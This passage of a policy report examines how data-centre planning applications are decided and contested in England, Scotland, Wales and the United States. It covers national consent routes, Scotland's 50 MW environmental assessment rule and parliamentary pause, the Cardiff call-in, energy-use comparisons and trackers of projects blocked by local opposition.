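| How residents take part | Comment for at least 21 days, then often speak briefly at committee | Register a written comment, then take part in an examination of up to six months |
| Arguing that the country has no need for data centres | Possible, but national policy gives the need substantial weight | Very difficult once the policy statement is final |
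| Compulsory purchase of land | Needs a separate order | Can be part of the same consent |
| Going to court | Within six weeks | Within six weeks |

The most obvious loss for residents is the council's vote. Under the ordinary system, they can press councillors who live nearby and need their support at the next election, but few ministers will lose their seats over one data centre. The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 also ends developers' duty to consult local people before applying for this kind of consent. The examination is mostly in writing, so residents may not see a barrister cross-examine the developer's experts, as they could at a public inquiry.

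Local opponents keep more safeguards under the national route than the phrase "presumption of consent" suggests. The council can submit a report on the local impact, which the minister has to consider, and the rules on environmental impact assessment still apply. Specialist examiners could also test a developer's claims about noise or water much more thoroughly in six months of questioning than a planning committee could in one evening. A well-organised group with expert help might do better under the national route than in front of councillors who wanted the investment, but a resident with a full-time job and no adviser would find it harder.

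The council's vote also had less force than it seems, since ministers had already overturned several refusals. But a refusal used to delay the developer by a year or more and put the council's reasons on record. In Iver, it gave residents several years of delay and one smaller scheme before they lost.

### The government's case and its critics

A minister told MPs that national policy will give developers and decision-makers more certainty (Parallel Parliament, *Draft Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, 2025). This is a reasonable argument for a very large campus. A council with a handful of planning officers may never have dealt with one, and the benefits may go to people all over the country while the harm is local. A single national policy would also mean that the need for data centres didn't have to be argued from the beginning at each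 inquiry.

The 2025 Act lets ministers direct individual large projects out of this route, according to Browne Jacobson's *Data centres and on site energy generation*.

Critics worry that the government will decide project by project how much data centre building is acceptable. In February 2026, eight months before the draft appeared, Foxglove, Global Action Plan, Friends of the Earth and three other groups wrote to the Technology Secretary (Foxglove's *Data centres National Policy Statement and environmental impact* (2026)). They wanted a way to assess the combined effect of all planned data centres on water and on the country's carbon budgets, the legal limits on its emissions. They also wanted every developer to show that its data centre would not increase the UK's overall emissions or worsen local water shortages.

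The point about combined effects is harder for the government to answer. Slough's need for capacity counted in favour of a single data centre at Iver, so it seems inconsistent to consider the need for all data centres together but the harm from each one separately. Requiring no increase in emissions is more debatable. Until the grid is much cleaner, almost any large new user of electricity would fail that test, including factories and railways, which most people wouldn't want to ban.

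A committee of MPs is examining the draft and has asked for evidence on whether the 100 MW threshold is right, whether the green belt protections are appropriate, and whether the draft deals properly with several data centres in one area (UK Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence* (2026)). Written evidence is due by 21 December 2026, and the committee scheduled its first public hearing for 7 December.

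Anyone can respond to the government's own consultation until 8 January 2027. This may be residents' best chance to argue about the national need for data centres, because it will be hard to raise in individual cases afterwards. The draft can influence decisions in the meantime. The minister told MPs that it may count as an "important and relevant matter" for any data centre on the national route, which now includes the two in Dartford and Norfolk.

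## How Scotland and Wales decide

Scotland and Wales have devolved governments that make their own planning rules, so England's draft policy will not determine planning decisions there. A developer in either country can't use the English national route to take the decision on a data centre away from the council. But the UK government still controls most energy policy, so Scottish and Welsh ministers have much more influence over where a data centre is built than over its electricity costs.

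Applications, appeals and call-ins otherwise work much as they do in England. In Scotland, a Reporter, the equivalent of an English planning inspector, usually decides an appeal, but ministers can "recall" it and decide it themselves.

### The refusal in Edinburgh

Scotland's national planning policy, National Planning Framework 4, supports "green data centres" as developments of national importance, but people disagree about what counts as one. In February 2026, Edinburgh councillors rejected a data centre on the site of former Royal Bank of Scotland offices in South Gyle, although planning officers had recommended approval (Wilson, 2026, *Edinburgh Council refuses planning permission for AI data centre*). The council concluded in its decision notice that the 213 MW scheme was not a green data centre and that nothing outweighed this (New Project Media, 2026, *Edinburgh Council rejects planning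 app for 213 MW Shelborn Drummond green site*).

The council then asked the Scottish Government for a national moratorium. Like an English council, it couldn't impose its own. Officials had warned that a policy of refusing every application would probably lead to a court challenge, according to Holyrood's *Scotland could block hyperscale data centres*.

### New rules for sites above 50 MW

On 17 August 2026 the Scottish Government told councils to notify ministers of any application for a data centre above 50 MW within seven days of validating it. Scotland's chief planner explains in the letter *Planning* (Simpson, 2026) that the rule also covers applications councils were already considering. The 50 MW threshold counts all the electricity available to the site, whereas England's proposed 100 MW threshold counts only electricity for the computers. At the efficiency sought in the Data Centre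 Covenant, a 50 MW site in Scotland would have about 38 MW for its computers.

Notification leaves the decision with the council, but ministers hear about a scheme early enough to intervene. In *Scotland's new data centre planning direction*, a planning lawyer writing for techUK points out that notification is neither a call-in nor a moratorium, and that it adds no new test for applications (Stewart, 2026).

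That day, Hannah Mary Goodlad, the public finance minister, recalled the South Gyle appeal and ordered environmental impact assessments (EIAs) for two other sites, one in Edinburgh and one in Fife, according to the Scottish Government's *Data centre planning direction* (2026).

A month later Goodlad made an EIA compulsory for all new data centres above 50 MW, with effect from 17 September. The Scottish Government's *Direction for new data centres* (2026) explains that officials will still decide case by case whether smaller ones need an assessment. The rule should prevent a repeat of the error at Iver, because officials can no longer excuse a large scheme from an EIA on the basis of non-binding promises.

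Campaigners claim some of the credit. Jones, who directs Action to Protect Rural Scotland, calls the charity's email campaign "incredibly effective". After it began on 9 September, 508 people wrote to members of the Scottish Parliament (MSPs), and the minister acted within a week. The emails may have affected the timing, but officials were probably working on the wider rule before the campaign started, because Goodlad had already ordered two individual assessments in August and had taken advice on the rule from the government's science advisers.

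### Whether the pause binds anyone

The Scottish Parliament debated data centres on 16 September, the day the government announced the EIA rule. The Scottish Greens proposed a moratorium on applications for new hyperscale sites, but MSPs replaced their text with a longer one, reproduced in full in *Parliament votes to pause data centre applications until guidance is in place* (Jones, 2026). The new text calls for national planning guidance and adds that Parliament "believes" there should be no decisions on hyperscale applications until the guidance is complete. The governing SNP, Labour and the Liberal Democrats voted for it, the Conservatives and Reform voted against, and the Greens abstained.

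The motion expresses Parliament's opinion and doesn't change planning law, so Euronews' *Scotland puts brakes on hyperscale AI data centre boom* (2026) overstated its effect by reporting a halt to new approvals. The day after the vote, ministers repeatedly said approvals before Christmas were "unlikely" but refused to use their powers to rule them out, according to Friends of the Earth Scotland's *Making sense of the Scottish Parliament vote on data centres* (2026). They could have called in the pending applications or directed councils not to grant permission.

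Without such an order, the pause depends largely on developers agreeing to wait. A Scottish council normally has four months to decide an application for a very large scheme. As in England, a developer that won't agree to a longer wait can appeal. But an appeal may gain it little, since ministers supported the pause and can recall the appeal to decide it themselves.

Stop Climate Chaos Scotland's *New developments regarding hyperscale data centres* (2026), a letter from a coalition of campaign groups, raised this problem with Goodlad on 29 September. The coalition wrote that the pause appeared to rest on a voluntary agreement between developer and council, and asked what would happen to an application due for a decision within days.

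The coalition also asked whether the EIA rule covered applications already lodged. Goodlad had told Parliament that it did, and *Progress on Data Centres in Scotland, but more work remains* (Arthur, 2026), a blog post by a Labour MP, describes the government's position the same way. But the coalition wanted the minister's answer in writing. It pointed out that the direction itself refers only to new applications, and a developer could rely on that wording to challenge the rule in court. The three largest disputes described below don't depend on the answer, because two of the developers had submitted environmental reports and ministers had separately ordered an assessment for the third.

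The guidance had still not appeared by 2 December 2026, when Scottish Legal News' *Holyrood committee sets out concerns over data centres* reported that MSPs on the Climate Action Committee had sent ministers their initial findings. Goodlad has promised to publish the guidance by the end of the year. The motion asks only for a progress report by then and full publication within 12 months, which would allow publication as late as September 2027.

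If the guidance arrives in December, the pause will end before the committee begins the second stage of its inquiry in early 2027. Witnesses have already told the committee that applicants might not operate the data centres themselves, as is common with speculative applications. The guidance should also define a "green data centre", which could decide cases like South Gyle. Stop Climate Chaos Scotland argues that the national framework uses the term only in connection with fibre broadband, and that the term should apply only to small sites.

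Nicola Taylor of ScotlandIS, a technology trade body, warned in August that extra scrutiny must not create further delays for investors, according to AGCC's *SNP tightens scrutiny of Scotland's AI data centre boom*. Three months is a short wait for a campus that would take years to build, but a year's wait with no firm end date could give a developer good reason to look elsewhere.

### Larbert, Auchtertool and Chapelcross

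In June the Scottish Greens counted 24 applications for data centres that would together need 6,000 MW, more than one and a half times Scotland's peak electricity demand. Three of the largest disputes are at Larbert, near Falkirk; Auchtertool, a village in Fife; and Chapelcross, a former nuclear power station near Annan in the south-west.

| Proposal | Size | Reported objections | Position by early December 2026 |
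|---|---|---|---|
| Larbert | 300 MW | Over 1,100 by June | Apparently still undecided |
| Auchtertool | 600 MW | Over 1,600 by August | EIA required |
| Chapelcross | 1,000 MW | Over 15,500, by the Greens' count | No recommendation from officers |

Larbert was the first real test of the pause. STV News' *'You don't want this where you live'* reports that the developer, Apatura, wants to build beside a business park, close to homes, a nursery, a care home and a hospital. Apatura says it chose the site for its location and its link to a nearby substation. CFOtech UK reports that the landowner is Scottish Enterprise, the Scottish Government's economic development agency. If ministers called in the application, they would be deciding the future of land owned by one of their own agencies.

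Falkirk Council held a hearing on the evening of Parliament's vote, in a sports hall that Jones describes as full. The council apparently let the 4 October deadline for a decision pass, since the Scottish Greens were still asking for objections on their campaign page, *Stop Larbert hyperscale data centre* (2026), when it was updated on 25 November. So the pause seems to have held at Larbert, though the law didn't require it.

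The Auchtertool scheme would cover more than 170 acres, an area larger than the village, according to TechRadar's *World's second-biggest data center proposed in Scotland meets "huge" opposition*. David Torrance, the local MSP, said he had never seen so many objections to a local plan in 25 years in politics. The "second-biggest" label is doubtful, since Chapelcross would have 400 MW more. DPEA's *EIA-250-002 (Environmental Impact Assessment)* (2026), the official case record, shows that ministers received a request on 15 June to decide whether the scheme needed an EIA, and ruled two months later that it did.

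Chapelcross has by far the most objections of the three. Its developer, CX Tech, says its £16.5 billion investment would support 750 construction jobs, 450 permanent jobs and 40 apprenticeships, according to Voltgrid News' *Chapelcross 1 GW Data Center* (2026). That is about £37 million per permanent job, compared with £25 million at Blyth. Even so, 450 jobs could matter a great deal in a rural area that has lost a power station. Campaigners reply that the data centre would be on farmland, not on the part of the site the station occupied.

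CX Tech also says that dedicated connections would supply renewable energy, so the campus would not use power that local homes and businesses need. It calls claims that the campus would raise household bills "completely incorrect". The Greens estimate that the campus would use 7 million megawatt-hours a year, an average of about 800 MW. Onshore wind farms typically average a quarter to a third of their maximum output, so matching that use with wind alone would take roughly 2,400–3,200 MW of turbines. The campus would also need another source of power, or a lot of storage, for when the wind dropped.

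The developer has a much stronger argument if it pays for new wind farms than if it buys the output of existing ones, because buying existing output would leave other customers to find replacement power. Dumfries and Galloway Council can ask for evidence about the supply, but it can't settle how a site this large would affect bills across Britain.

The CX Tech and Auchtertool applications are both for permission in principle, which, like the outline permission at Iver, leaves the layout and design until later. This saves a developer from paying for detailed plans that the council might reject, but Stop Climate Chaos Scotland complains that many such applications contain too little detail. Residents may have to comment on noise before they know where the fans will be. Councils can ask for more information before they decide.

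At Chapelcross, officers still have to write their report, and the council must hold a hearing because the scheme is a national development. A decision is unlikely before the guidance appears if ministers publish it on time. On 29 November the Greens urged the council to refuse permission. A refusal before the guidance is ready would also go against the motion, which asks councils to delay all decisions, including refusals.

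### Cardiff

In Wales the largest dispute is over a park-and-ride site in Llanrumney, in the east of Cardiff. Hospital staff and patients use its 1,000 spaces. Cardiff Council wants to sell the land to Curtis Hall, a developer that plans to build a data centre there. Gogarty (2026), in *An AI sock puppet might be Cardiff data centre's only supporter*, reports more than 3,000 objections. The council listed two comments in support and seems to have misclassified one.

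Campaigners believe the data centre plan has attracted more objections than any other in Welsh planning history. Shipton (2026), in *Council accused of rushing controversial data centre plan*, makes the narrower claim that it has attracted more individual objections than any other plan in the council's history.

One major concern is the site's power supply. Curtis Hall plans to use gas turbines until it has a grid connection, which some politicians fear could take five years or longer.

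The council was also deciding whether to grant planning permission to the company it wanted to sell the land to. British councils can lawfully do this if the planning committee ignores the money from the sale, but residents have reason to doubt that it will.

Welsh ministers first stepped in at the start of September with a holding direction (Molloy, 2026, *Data centre plans put on hold as ministers intervene*). This order stops a council from granting permission while ministers consider whether to take over the decision. Planning officers still recommended approval in early November, and the committee was due to vote the following week. Campaigners argued that granting permission could be unlawful (Shipton, 2026, *Campaigners bid to block consideration of controversial data centre scheme*).

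Nobody had to test that argument, because the Welsh Government called in the application less than 24 hours before the meeting (Shipton, 2026, *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government*). Opponents celebrated, because they had feared that councillors would follow their officers' advice. But ministers could still approve the data centre.

Campaigners in England tend to fear ministers' involvement because ministers there have approved several schemes that councils refused. In Cardiff, the council looked likely to approve the scheme, so a call-in by Welsh ministers was unlikely to leave opponents worse off.

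### What thousands of objections can do

Cardiff's planning officers recommended approval despite the record number of objections. As in England, officers weigh the planning reasons people give, not the number of letters. Edinburgh's councillors had a reason in national policy to refuse the South Gyle scheme, regardless of how many people wrote in.

A large total is also hard to interpret. The Greens' figure for Chapelcross comes from the party's own online campaign, and nobody has published a check for duplicates or for how many objectors live nearby. By 19 November the council had received more than 10,000 representations, which can include letters of support. Both counts may be right, since they cover different dates and the council was still working through the representations. Completing a two-minute form is good evidence that someone opposes the project, but weaker evidence of how strongly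 they feel or how the project would affect them.

The number of objections probably matters more to ministers and members of parliament than to planning officers. MSPs raised data centres in their own constituencies during the September debate, and Welsh ministers took over the Cardiff case after months of protest. But the projects' size would have given ministers a reason to intervene anyway, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the objections.

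The Scottish guidance could give the number of objections a more formal role. The September motion states that decisions on data centres must be based on "community consent", which planning law does not require. If ministers put that into the guidance, they will have to define the community and say how a council should measure its consent. Neither could be determined from the count of online objections at Chapelcross.

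## How the size of a project changes who decides and who objects

Scotland requires an environmental impact assessment (EIA) for data centres above 50 MW, and England's draft policy would open the national planning route to projects from 100 MW. Both thresholds use electrical power as a measure of how much a project matters. Power is a good guide to the effect on the grid, but many of the things residents object to depend more on how close the building is, how tall it is or what land it would cover.

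### Converting megawatts into homes

A data centre that draws a steady 100 MW uses 876 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year (100 MW × 8,760 hours). The average American home used 863 kWh a month in 2024, or 10,356 kWh over the year, according to federal data in the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *2024 Average Monthly Bill*. The average British home used 3,323 kWh a year, according to the UK energy department's *Subnational electricity and gas consumption summary report 2024* (2025).

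| Steady load | Electricity per year | Average US homes | Average British homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 87.6 GWh | 8,500 | 26,000 |
| 100 MW | 876 GWh | 85,000 | 264,000 |
| 1,000 MW | 8,760 GWh | 846,000 | 2.6 million |

A data centre uses as much electricity as three times as many British homes as American ones, because British homes use much less electricity. Most British homes burn gas for heat, and only 8.5% of households in England and Wales rely on electricity alone for central heating. In the United States, air conditioning, electric heating and hot water account for about 46% of a typical home's electricity use, according to *Average Home Electricity Usage by State (2026)*, a page on the energy retail site Electric Choice. Without those three uses, the American average would still be about 5,600 kWh a year, so bigger homes and more appliances probably explain much of the remaining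 difference.

A campaigner can honestly get a higher British number by using a typical home's consumption instead of the mean. Ofgem's *Summary of changes to energy price cap* (2026) uses 2,500 kWh a year for a typical home, which is close to the median, and on that basis 100 MW matches the use of 350,000 homes. The mean is better for this comparison because multiplying it by the number of homes gives their total electricity use.

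Few data centres draw their full capacity all year, however. The UK's data centres have about 2 GW of capacity but use around 2.5% of the country's electricity, an average of roughly 0.7 GW. The table's figure for a site that can draw at most 100 MW is therefore an upper limit. A site that trains AI models may run closer to that limit than most.

Even so, one large site is a big addition by British standards. The annual electricity that British data centres took from the grid rose by 1,300 GWh between 2020 and 2024, according to DESNZ's *Data centre electricity consumption in Great Britain 2020 to 2024*. A site drawing a steady 150 MW would use about that much in a year.

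### Power, land and height

A data centre's power determines how much demand it adds to the grid and how much heat its cooling system has to remove. The area of the site determines how much farmland or habitat it takes up, and the height of the buildings affects how far away people can see them. These three measures don't rise in proportion. The Auchtertool scheme in Fife would put 600 MW on about 170 acres, about twice as much power per acre as the Iver scheme, which would put 90 MW on about 54 acres.

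Building upwards can save land, but it makes the site more visible. A proposed data centre near Bridgwater in Somerset would cover 319 acres and still have buildings up to 28 metres high, according to *Massive data centre could be built near Devon* (Mumby, 2026).

The largest projects can also draw objections that small ones would not. Fermi's Project Matador in Texas includes plans for nuclear power, so Amarillo's city council asked the company's head, Toby Neugebauer, what would happen to the waste. He said it would need to go to Nevada, which was not accepting any, according to 404 Media's *Texans Are Fighting a 6,000 Acre Nuclear-Powered Datacenter*.

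### Three projects in five settings

If three data centres drawing 10, 60 and 150 MW in total met the efficiency target in the Data Centre Covenant, their computers would use about 8, 46 and 115 MW of that. Only the 150 MW site would exceed England's proposed threshold, which applies to the computers' power alone. Both it and the 60 MW site would exceed Scotland's, which applies to total power.

| Setting | Who decides | Is an EIA certain? | Where residents can stop or change the project |
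|---|---|---|---|
| US county, by-right | Planning staff, at all three sizes | No | By showing that the design breaks a standard, or through any state permits the site needs |
| US county, rezoning needed | Elected officials, at all three sizes | No, though some states require a similar review | At the hearing and vote, in court, and in some states through a referendum |
| English council | The council at all three sizes, unless ministers or an inspector take over | No | Through comments, the committee vote and the courts |
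| England's proposed national route | 10 and 60 MW: the council. 150 MW: a minister, if the developer requests this and the minister agrees | No, though likely at 150 MW | 10 and 60 MW: as above. 150 MW: in the examination and the courts |
| Scotland | The council at all three sizes, unless ministers take over | 10 MW: no. 60 and 150 MW: yes | Through comments, the committee vote and the courts, or by persuading ministers to call it in |

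In the two American settings, zoning matters more than size. The 150 MW project needs no vote if its land already has the right zoning, while the 10 MW project needs a public hearing if its land does not. The prospect of losing a vote can be enough to make developers withdraw. Fortune (2026) reports that developers in Matthews, North Carolina, took a project off the agenda after the mayor told them it faced unanimous defeat.

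Size still has an indirect effect. Recent American projects use 0.5–1.5 acres per megawatt. At that ratio, a 10 MW data centre needs 5–15 acres, which may fit on an ordinary industrial plot. A 150 MW campus needs 75–225 acres, and a developer is less likely to find that much land already zoned for the purpose. Some places have also added their own size thresholds, such as Birmingham's threshold of 20 MW, which would apply to the two larger projects.

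A 150 MW data centre could avoid an environmental impact assessment (EIA) in England, where no set number of megawatts triggers one automatically, but a 60 MW data centre in Scotland could not. Business Quarter reports that the two buildings at Houghton Regis got full permission on 27 October 2026 without an EIA. The site already had an environmental permit, but that regulates particular activities there and doesn't settle whether the council should have asked for an EIA.

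### A data centre beside a London housing estate

On the Wesley Estate in Park Royal, west London, about 240 homes face a data centre near a playground. Residents hear it when they open their windows, according to The Urban Activist's *Why There Is Community Opposition to Data Centres* (2026). Olivia Law-Zygadlo, who now campaigns against data centres in the area, noticed a constant buzzing at the playground before she knew what the building was.

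In July 2026 workers began demolishing an old building opposite the estate. The only announcement was a notice on a lamppost, which few residents saw. Residents later received a letter inviting them to an informal consultation about another data centre, which the developer Kao Data wants to build right beside their homes.

The noise complaint is the campaigners' best-supported objection. During a summer heatwave, an 83-year-old resident recorded 39°C indoors, two degrees above the outdoor temperature shown on a phone. But homes often get hotter than the air outside in a heatwave, so the reading is weak evidence that the data centre heated the home. Law-Zygadlo's son has had breathing difficulties, but Law-Zygadlo says the family can't attribute them to the data centre.

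Distance can affect how much noise reaches a home more than the size of the site does. A site with ten times as many fans as another is 10 decibels louder at the same distance, but moving ten times further away in open country cuts the sound by about 20 decibels. The larger site would therefore be about 10 decibels quieter at a home 500 metres away than the smaller site at a home 50 metres away.

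### The 850-acre proposal near Bideford

In north Devon, one of the main objections to a proposed data centre is its size. Xlinks, the company behind a stalled plan to bring electricity from Morocco to Britain, wants to build a 1.5 GW data centre and a 1.8 GW battery site between Great Torrington and two nearby villages. The site would cover 850 acres, almost twice the area of the largest AI data centre yet approved in the UK, according to Devon CPRE's *Massive AI datacentre and Battery System proposed in Devon*. Five buildings would be 40 metres high, about the height of Exeter Cathedral's towers. The batteries would fill 2,700 shipping containers, according to Goodleigh Parish Council's *Proposed Devon Data Campus and Battery Storage Site* (2026).

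At full load, the computers alone would use about 13,100 GWh a year, as much as 4 million average British homes or 5% of the electricity used in Great Britain in 2024. The effect on the grid therefore matters nationally as well as locally.

Xlinks says the data campus would take up just over a third of the site, while opponents say the whole site would be larger than Great Torrington, according to FarmingUK's *£13bn Devon data centre plan delayed amid farmland concerns*. The loss of farmland may count for less in a planning decision than the acreage suggests. English policy gives special protection to land graded 1 to 3a, and Devon CPRE says only 10% of the site is grade 3a and the rest is mainly 3b. The objection about the view is probably stronger, because trees can't hide a 40-metre building.

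A project can use water fairly efficiently and still use too much for its surroundings. *Council backed Devon AI datacentre before it went public* (Stan, 2026) cites a document, obtained by campaigners, which estimated that the Devon site could use 2.9 billion litres a year in severe heat and drought. At full load, that is about 0.22 litres per kWh, roughly half the rate at the Microsoft site in Iowa. The annual total, however, is about what 57,000 people use at home, at 140 litres a day each. Xlinks says the figure came from an old design and that the campus would mainly reuse water and top it up with rain.

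Xlinks also expects an investment of up to £13.8 billion to create 600–1,200 permanent jobs. At the number of jobs per pound expected in Blyth, £13.8 billion would create about 550, just below that range.

More than 200 people came to the campaign's first public meeting in June 2026, and an online group had over 5,000 members within a week, according to The Ecologist's *Campaigners battle 'monstrous megalith' AI centre* (2026). A county councillor, Cheryl Cottle-Hunkin, started a national petition for a pause on data centres and battery sites outside the AI Growth Zones. It had passed 36,000 signatures by late September, but the government had already rejected a pause, saying that such projects face planning and environmental checks.

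Size is only part of the reason for this anger. The documents also showed that Torridge District Council had been in private talks with Xlinks since March 2025 and had sent a letter of support that April, more than a year before the public knew about the plan. The council says early talks are standard and don't mean it has approved anything.

Some local people were also campaigning before they heard about the data centre. Developers have proposed solar farms and batteries clustered around Alverdiscott, and residents formed a group in September 2025 to fight a 279-acre scheme, according to Hello Rayo's *More than 40 objections to huge battery storage site in Torridge*. The battery site in that headline would have at least 50 containers, under 2% of the number in Xlinks's plan.

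### Whether opposition rises with size

Among the three largest Scottish disputes, objections rise with project size, but not in proportion. Auchtertool would be twice as large as Larbert but had only about 50% more objections, in a count taken two months later. Chapelcross would be less than twice as large as Auchtertool and has nearly ten times as many objections, though the Chapelcross count comes from the Scottish Greens' own online campaign.

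Cardiff is a clear exception. The data centre planned for the park-and-ride site there has drawn nearly twice as many objections as the proposal in Auchtertool, a village in Fife. Far more people live near a city site than a village one, so a large number of objections may partly reflect the size of the local population.

Size seems to have a more consistent effect on who objects. One protester against a data centre under construction in Vineland, New Jersey, was a parent who lives about three miles away and worries about asthma and the cost of power and water, according to WHYY's *Vineland residents are protesting AI data center as concerns mount*. Few people would have reason to think about a small data centre three miles away. People also expect more from large projects. At a meeting about a 1.2 GW proposal in Delaware City, a resident complained that the promised jobs were too few for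 its size, according to WHYY's *New Castle County residents fight back against proposed data center*.

National organisations often join disputes over the largest sites, but they also contest smaller ones. In east London, a legal charity is helping residents oppose a data centre of up to 400,000 square metres on green belt land, according to ELF's *Green Belt at Risk* (2026). Foxglove and Global Action Plan went to court over the 90 MW data centre at Iver, and Foxglove is preparing to do the same over the two buildings at Houghton Regis. A ruling on a modest data centre can affect every later application, so campaigners have reasons besides size to choose a case.

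Projects on the edge of a village can draw both urban and rural objections. In Abbots Langley, residents of a converted medieval barn were fighting a data centre planned for the field across the road, according to ABC News' *As data center industry booms, an English village becomes a battleground*. They would lose the field and live next to the data centre.

### Splitting a project to avoid a threshold

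A threshold that adds scrutiny gives developers a reason to stay below it. In Scotland, a hypothetical 60 MW project would need an environmental impact assessment, but two 30 MW projects next to each other would not automatically need one. The developer could also reduce the plan to 49 MW and ask to expand later.

England's national route creates the opposite incentive, because it gives developers an extra option. A company facing a hostile council could enlarge a 90 MW project or combine two neighbouring ones to qualify for a minister's decision. Developers can still apply to the council if they expect its support, whatever the project's size. Xlinks's data centre is 15 times the proposed threshold, yet the company plans to apply to Torridge council, which sent it a letter of support, though the letter may not be the reason.

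Xlinks also plans separate applications for the data centre and the battery. Splitting them wouldn't bring the data centre below any of the thresholds above, and a battery could be useful to the grid on its own. But councillors might consider the traffic, noise and lost land from each project without giving enough weight to the total. A single assessment covering both would largely prevent that.

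British officials can treat linked applications as one project when they decide whether it needs an environmental impact assessment (EIA). They can consider whether the applications have the same owner, were submitted together and depend on each other. Two 30 MW applications that share a substation would be easy to recognise as one project. The decision is harder when a developer builds 45 MW and applies for another 45 MW five years later, since companies often wait for tenants before they expand. Birmingham's moratorium addressed part of this problem by covering expansions as well as new sites.

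Many separate projects can also add up to a very large one without anyone trying to avoid a rule. Electricity use in Slough rose by 82% between 2015 and 2024, and DESNZ calculates that it would have fallen by 15% without data centres. Park Royal now has eight operating data centres, with three more proposed or under construction. A threshold applied to each application separately can miss the combined effect on local residents.

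### Whether megawatts are the right measure

Peeroo and Wolf point out that a data centre's effects depend on its location, technology and energy supply as well as its scale. In Southaven, Mississippi, for example, SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed gas turbines to power a nearby data centre. Scientific American describes a constant drone from the turbines inside people's homes, despite a $7 million sound wall. A data centre of the same size with a grid connection would not need those turbines.

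Power is a practical threshold because officials can check it against the grid connection before construction, whereas a noise forecast depends on equipment the developer may not have chosen yet. Larger sites also put more demand on the grid wherever they are. A power limit is therefore a sensible way to decide which projects must have an assessment, but falling below it is a poor reason to exempt a project. A second trigger, such as being within 200 metres of homes or using generators for everyday power, would cover a small data centre beside a housing estate that a 50 MW rule would miss.

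## Whether local opposition stops projects

Local opposition has stopped dozens of large American data centres since 2023, and the number is rising. It is much less certain how many would have gone ahead without it. Many published totals include delayed projects as well as cancelled ones, and projects also fail because they lack power, equipment or a tenant.

### Blocked, delayed, moved and changed

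A project is blocked if officials refuse it or the developer gives up. It is delayed if it is late but the developer is still trying to build it. Some developers move a project by withdrawing it from one place and proposing a similar one elsewhere. Others change it, for example by putting a smaller building on the same site. Blocking or moving a project can satisfy a neighbour who wants no data centre at all, but changing it cannot, and a delayed project may still be built.

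Adding these outcomes together gives a large total that is hard to interpret. In Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers about two years up to March 2025, blocked projects made up only $18 billion of the total, and $14 billion of that came from one plan in Arizona. The developer, Tract, withdrew the plan in May 2024 after residents pressed officials not to approve a rezoning. Three months later, it announced a similar project nearby with the mayor's support. Without Tract's plan, the blocked projects were worth just under $4 billion, or 6% of the total.

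The blocked total also includes a $500 million data centre that DC Blox proposed near Richmond, Virginia. The company withdrew the proposal in November 2024, then announced a building a third of the size on the same site. The new plan is further from homes and uses only land that doesn't need rezoning, so it no longer requires a public vote.

Local governments had already voted for some of the "delayed" projects. Planning commissioners in Powhatan County, Virginia, deferred a $3 billion project in July 2024, and the county approved it three months later. Fort Worth's council approved the zoning for another project, although the developer still needed approval for its site plan.

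But delayed projects can also fail. The Prince William Digital Gateway accounted for $24.7 billion of the delayed total, more than half, and QTS abandoned it in 2026. A combined total can therefore overstate or understate what opposition eventually stops.

### The count of 75 projects in early 2026

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March 2026. Its free summary does not separate blocked projects from delayed ones. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, sells its project-level data, so it has a commercial reason to make the political risk to projects look large. However, its earlier report warned that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape".

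Most of the 75 projects were probably delayed rather than cancelled. Fortune (2026) reports more than 20 cancellations in the same quarter. That figure may come from a different tracker, but if all the cancelled projects were among the 75, they made up a little over a quarter of the total.

Data Center Watch's earlier report defines a project as blocked if local authorities deny it a permit or if the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition. A permit denial is easy to check, but classifying a withdrawal means judging the developer's motives. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a 250 MW project in Wake County, North Carolina, that Natelli Investments withdrew. The company blamed zoning ordinance changes that had delayed construction, but residents had also protested, signed petitions and spoken at public meetings. The zoning changes and the opposition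 could both have led to the withdrawal, and residents may have influenced the changes.

The $130 billion is based on the announced values of projects, not on money that anyone has lost. An announced value is the developer's own estimate of what a whole campus will cost, often over many years, and the developer doesn't need to have the money when it announces the project. The research firm Wood Mackenzie found that much of the planned American capacity belongs to new developers with a few massive, speculative projects, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). Blocking a $10 billion project that had no tenant or power may not prevent any construction.

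The total can also be too low because it leaves out projects with no announced value. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) estimates that only about 60% of projects disclose a value, and early proposals, which are the most likely to fail, often don't.

### Later quarters and other trackers

Data Center Watch's total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that these were equivalent to more than half of the large projects Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. The number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter, but only to 843 in the second.

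The best breakdown for the third quarter comes from Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct. It found that community opposition stopped 16 projects, compared with seven in the same quarter of 2025 (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and stopped another four through zoning bans (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Developers withdrew the other five. The 11 official decisions are better evidence that opposition mattered than the withdrawals, because a developer can withdraw for reasons it never makes public.

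| Source | Period | What it counts | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune, on Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | $156bn |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130bn |
| TechSpot, on Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68bn |
| McLaren, on Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64bn |
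| Heatmap | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | About $130bn |

Heatmap's value for the third quarter is about twice Relae's, although both are meant to cover only projects that ended after local opposition. The companies probably include different projects or value them differently.

Counts of cancelled projects also differed for the winter of 2025–26. The Guardian counted 26 cancellations in December and January. By late February, the Uptime Institute, which researches the data centre industry, had identified four cancellations in 2026 and another four projects that were unlikely to go ahead (Smolaks, 2026, *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows*). Uptime counted only cases in which public opposition played a key role.

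The upward trend is more reliable than any single total. Smolaks cites Heatmap's count of cancellations caused by local opposition, which rose from two in 2023 to six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. Some of the increase may come from more proposed projects and more press attention, but better record-keeping alone can't explain a twelvefold rise in two years.

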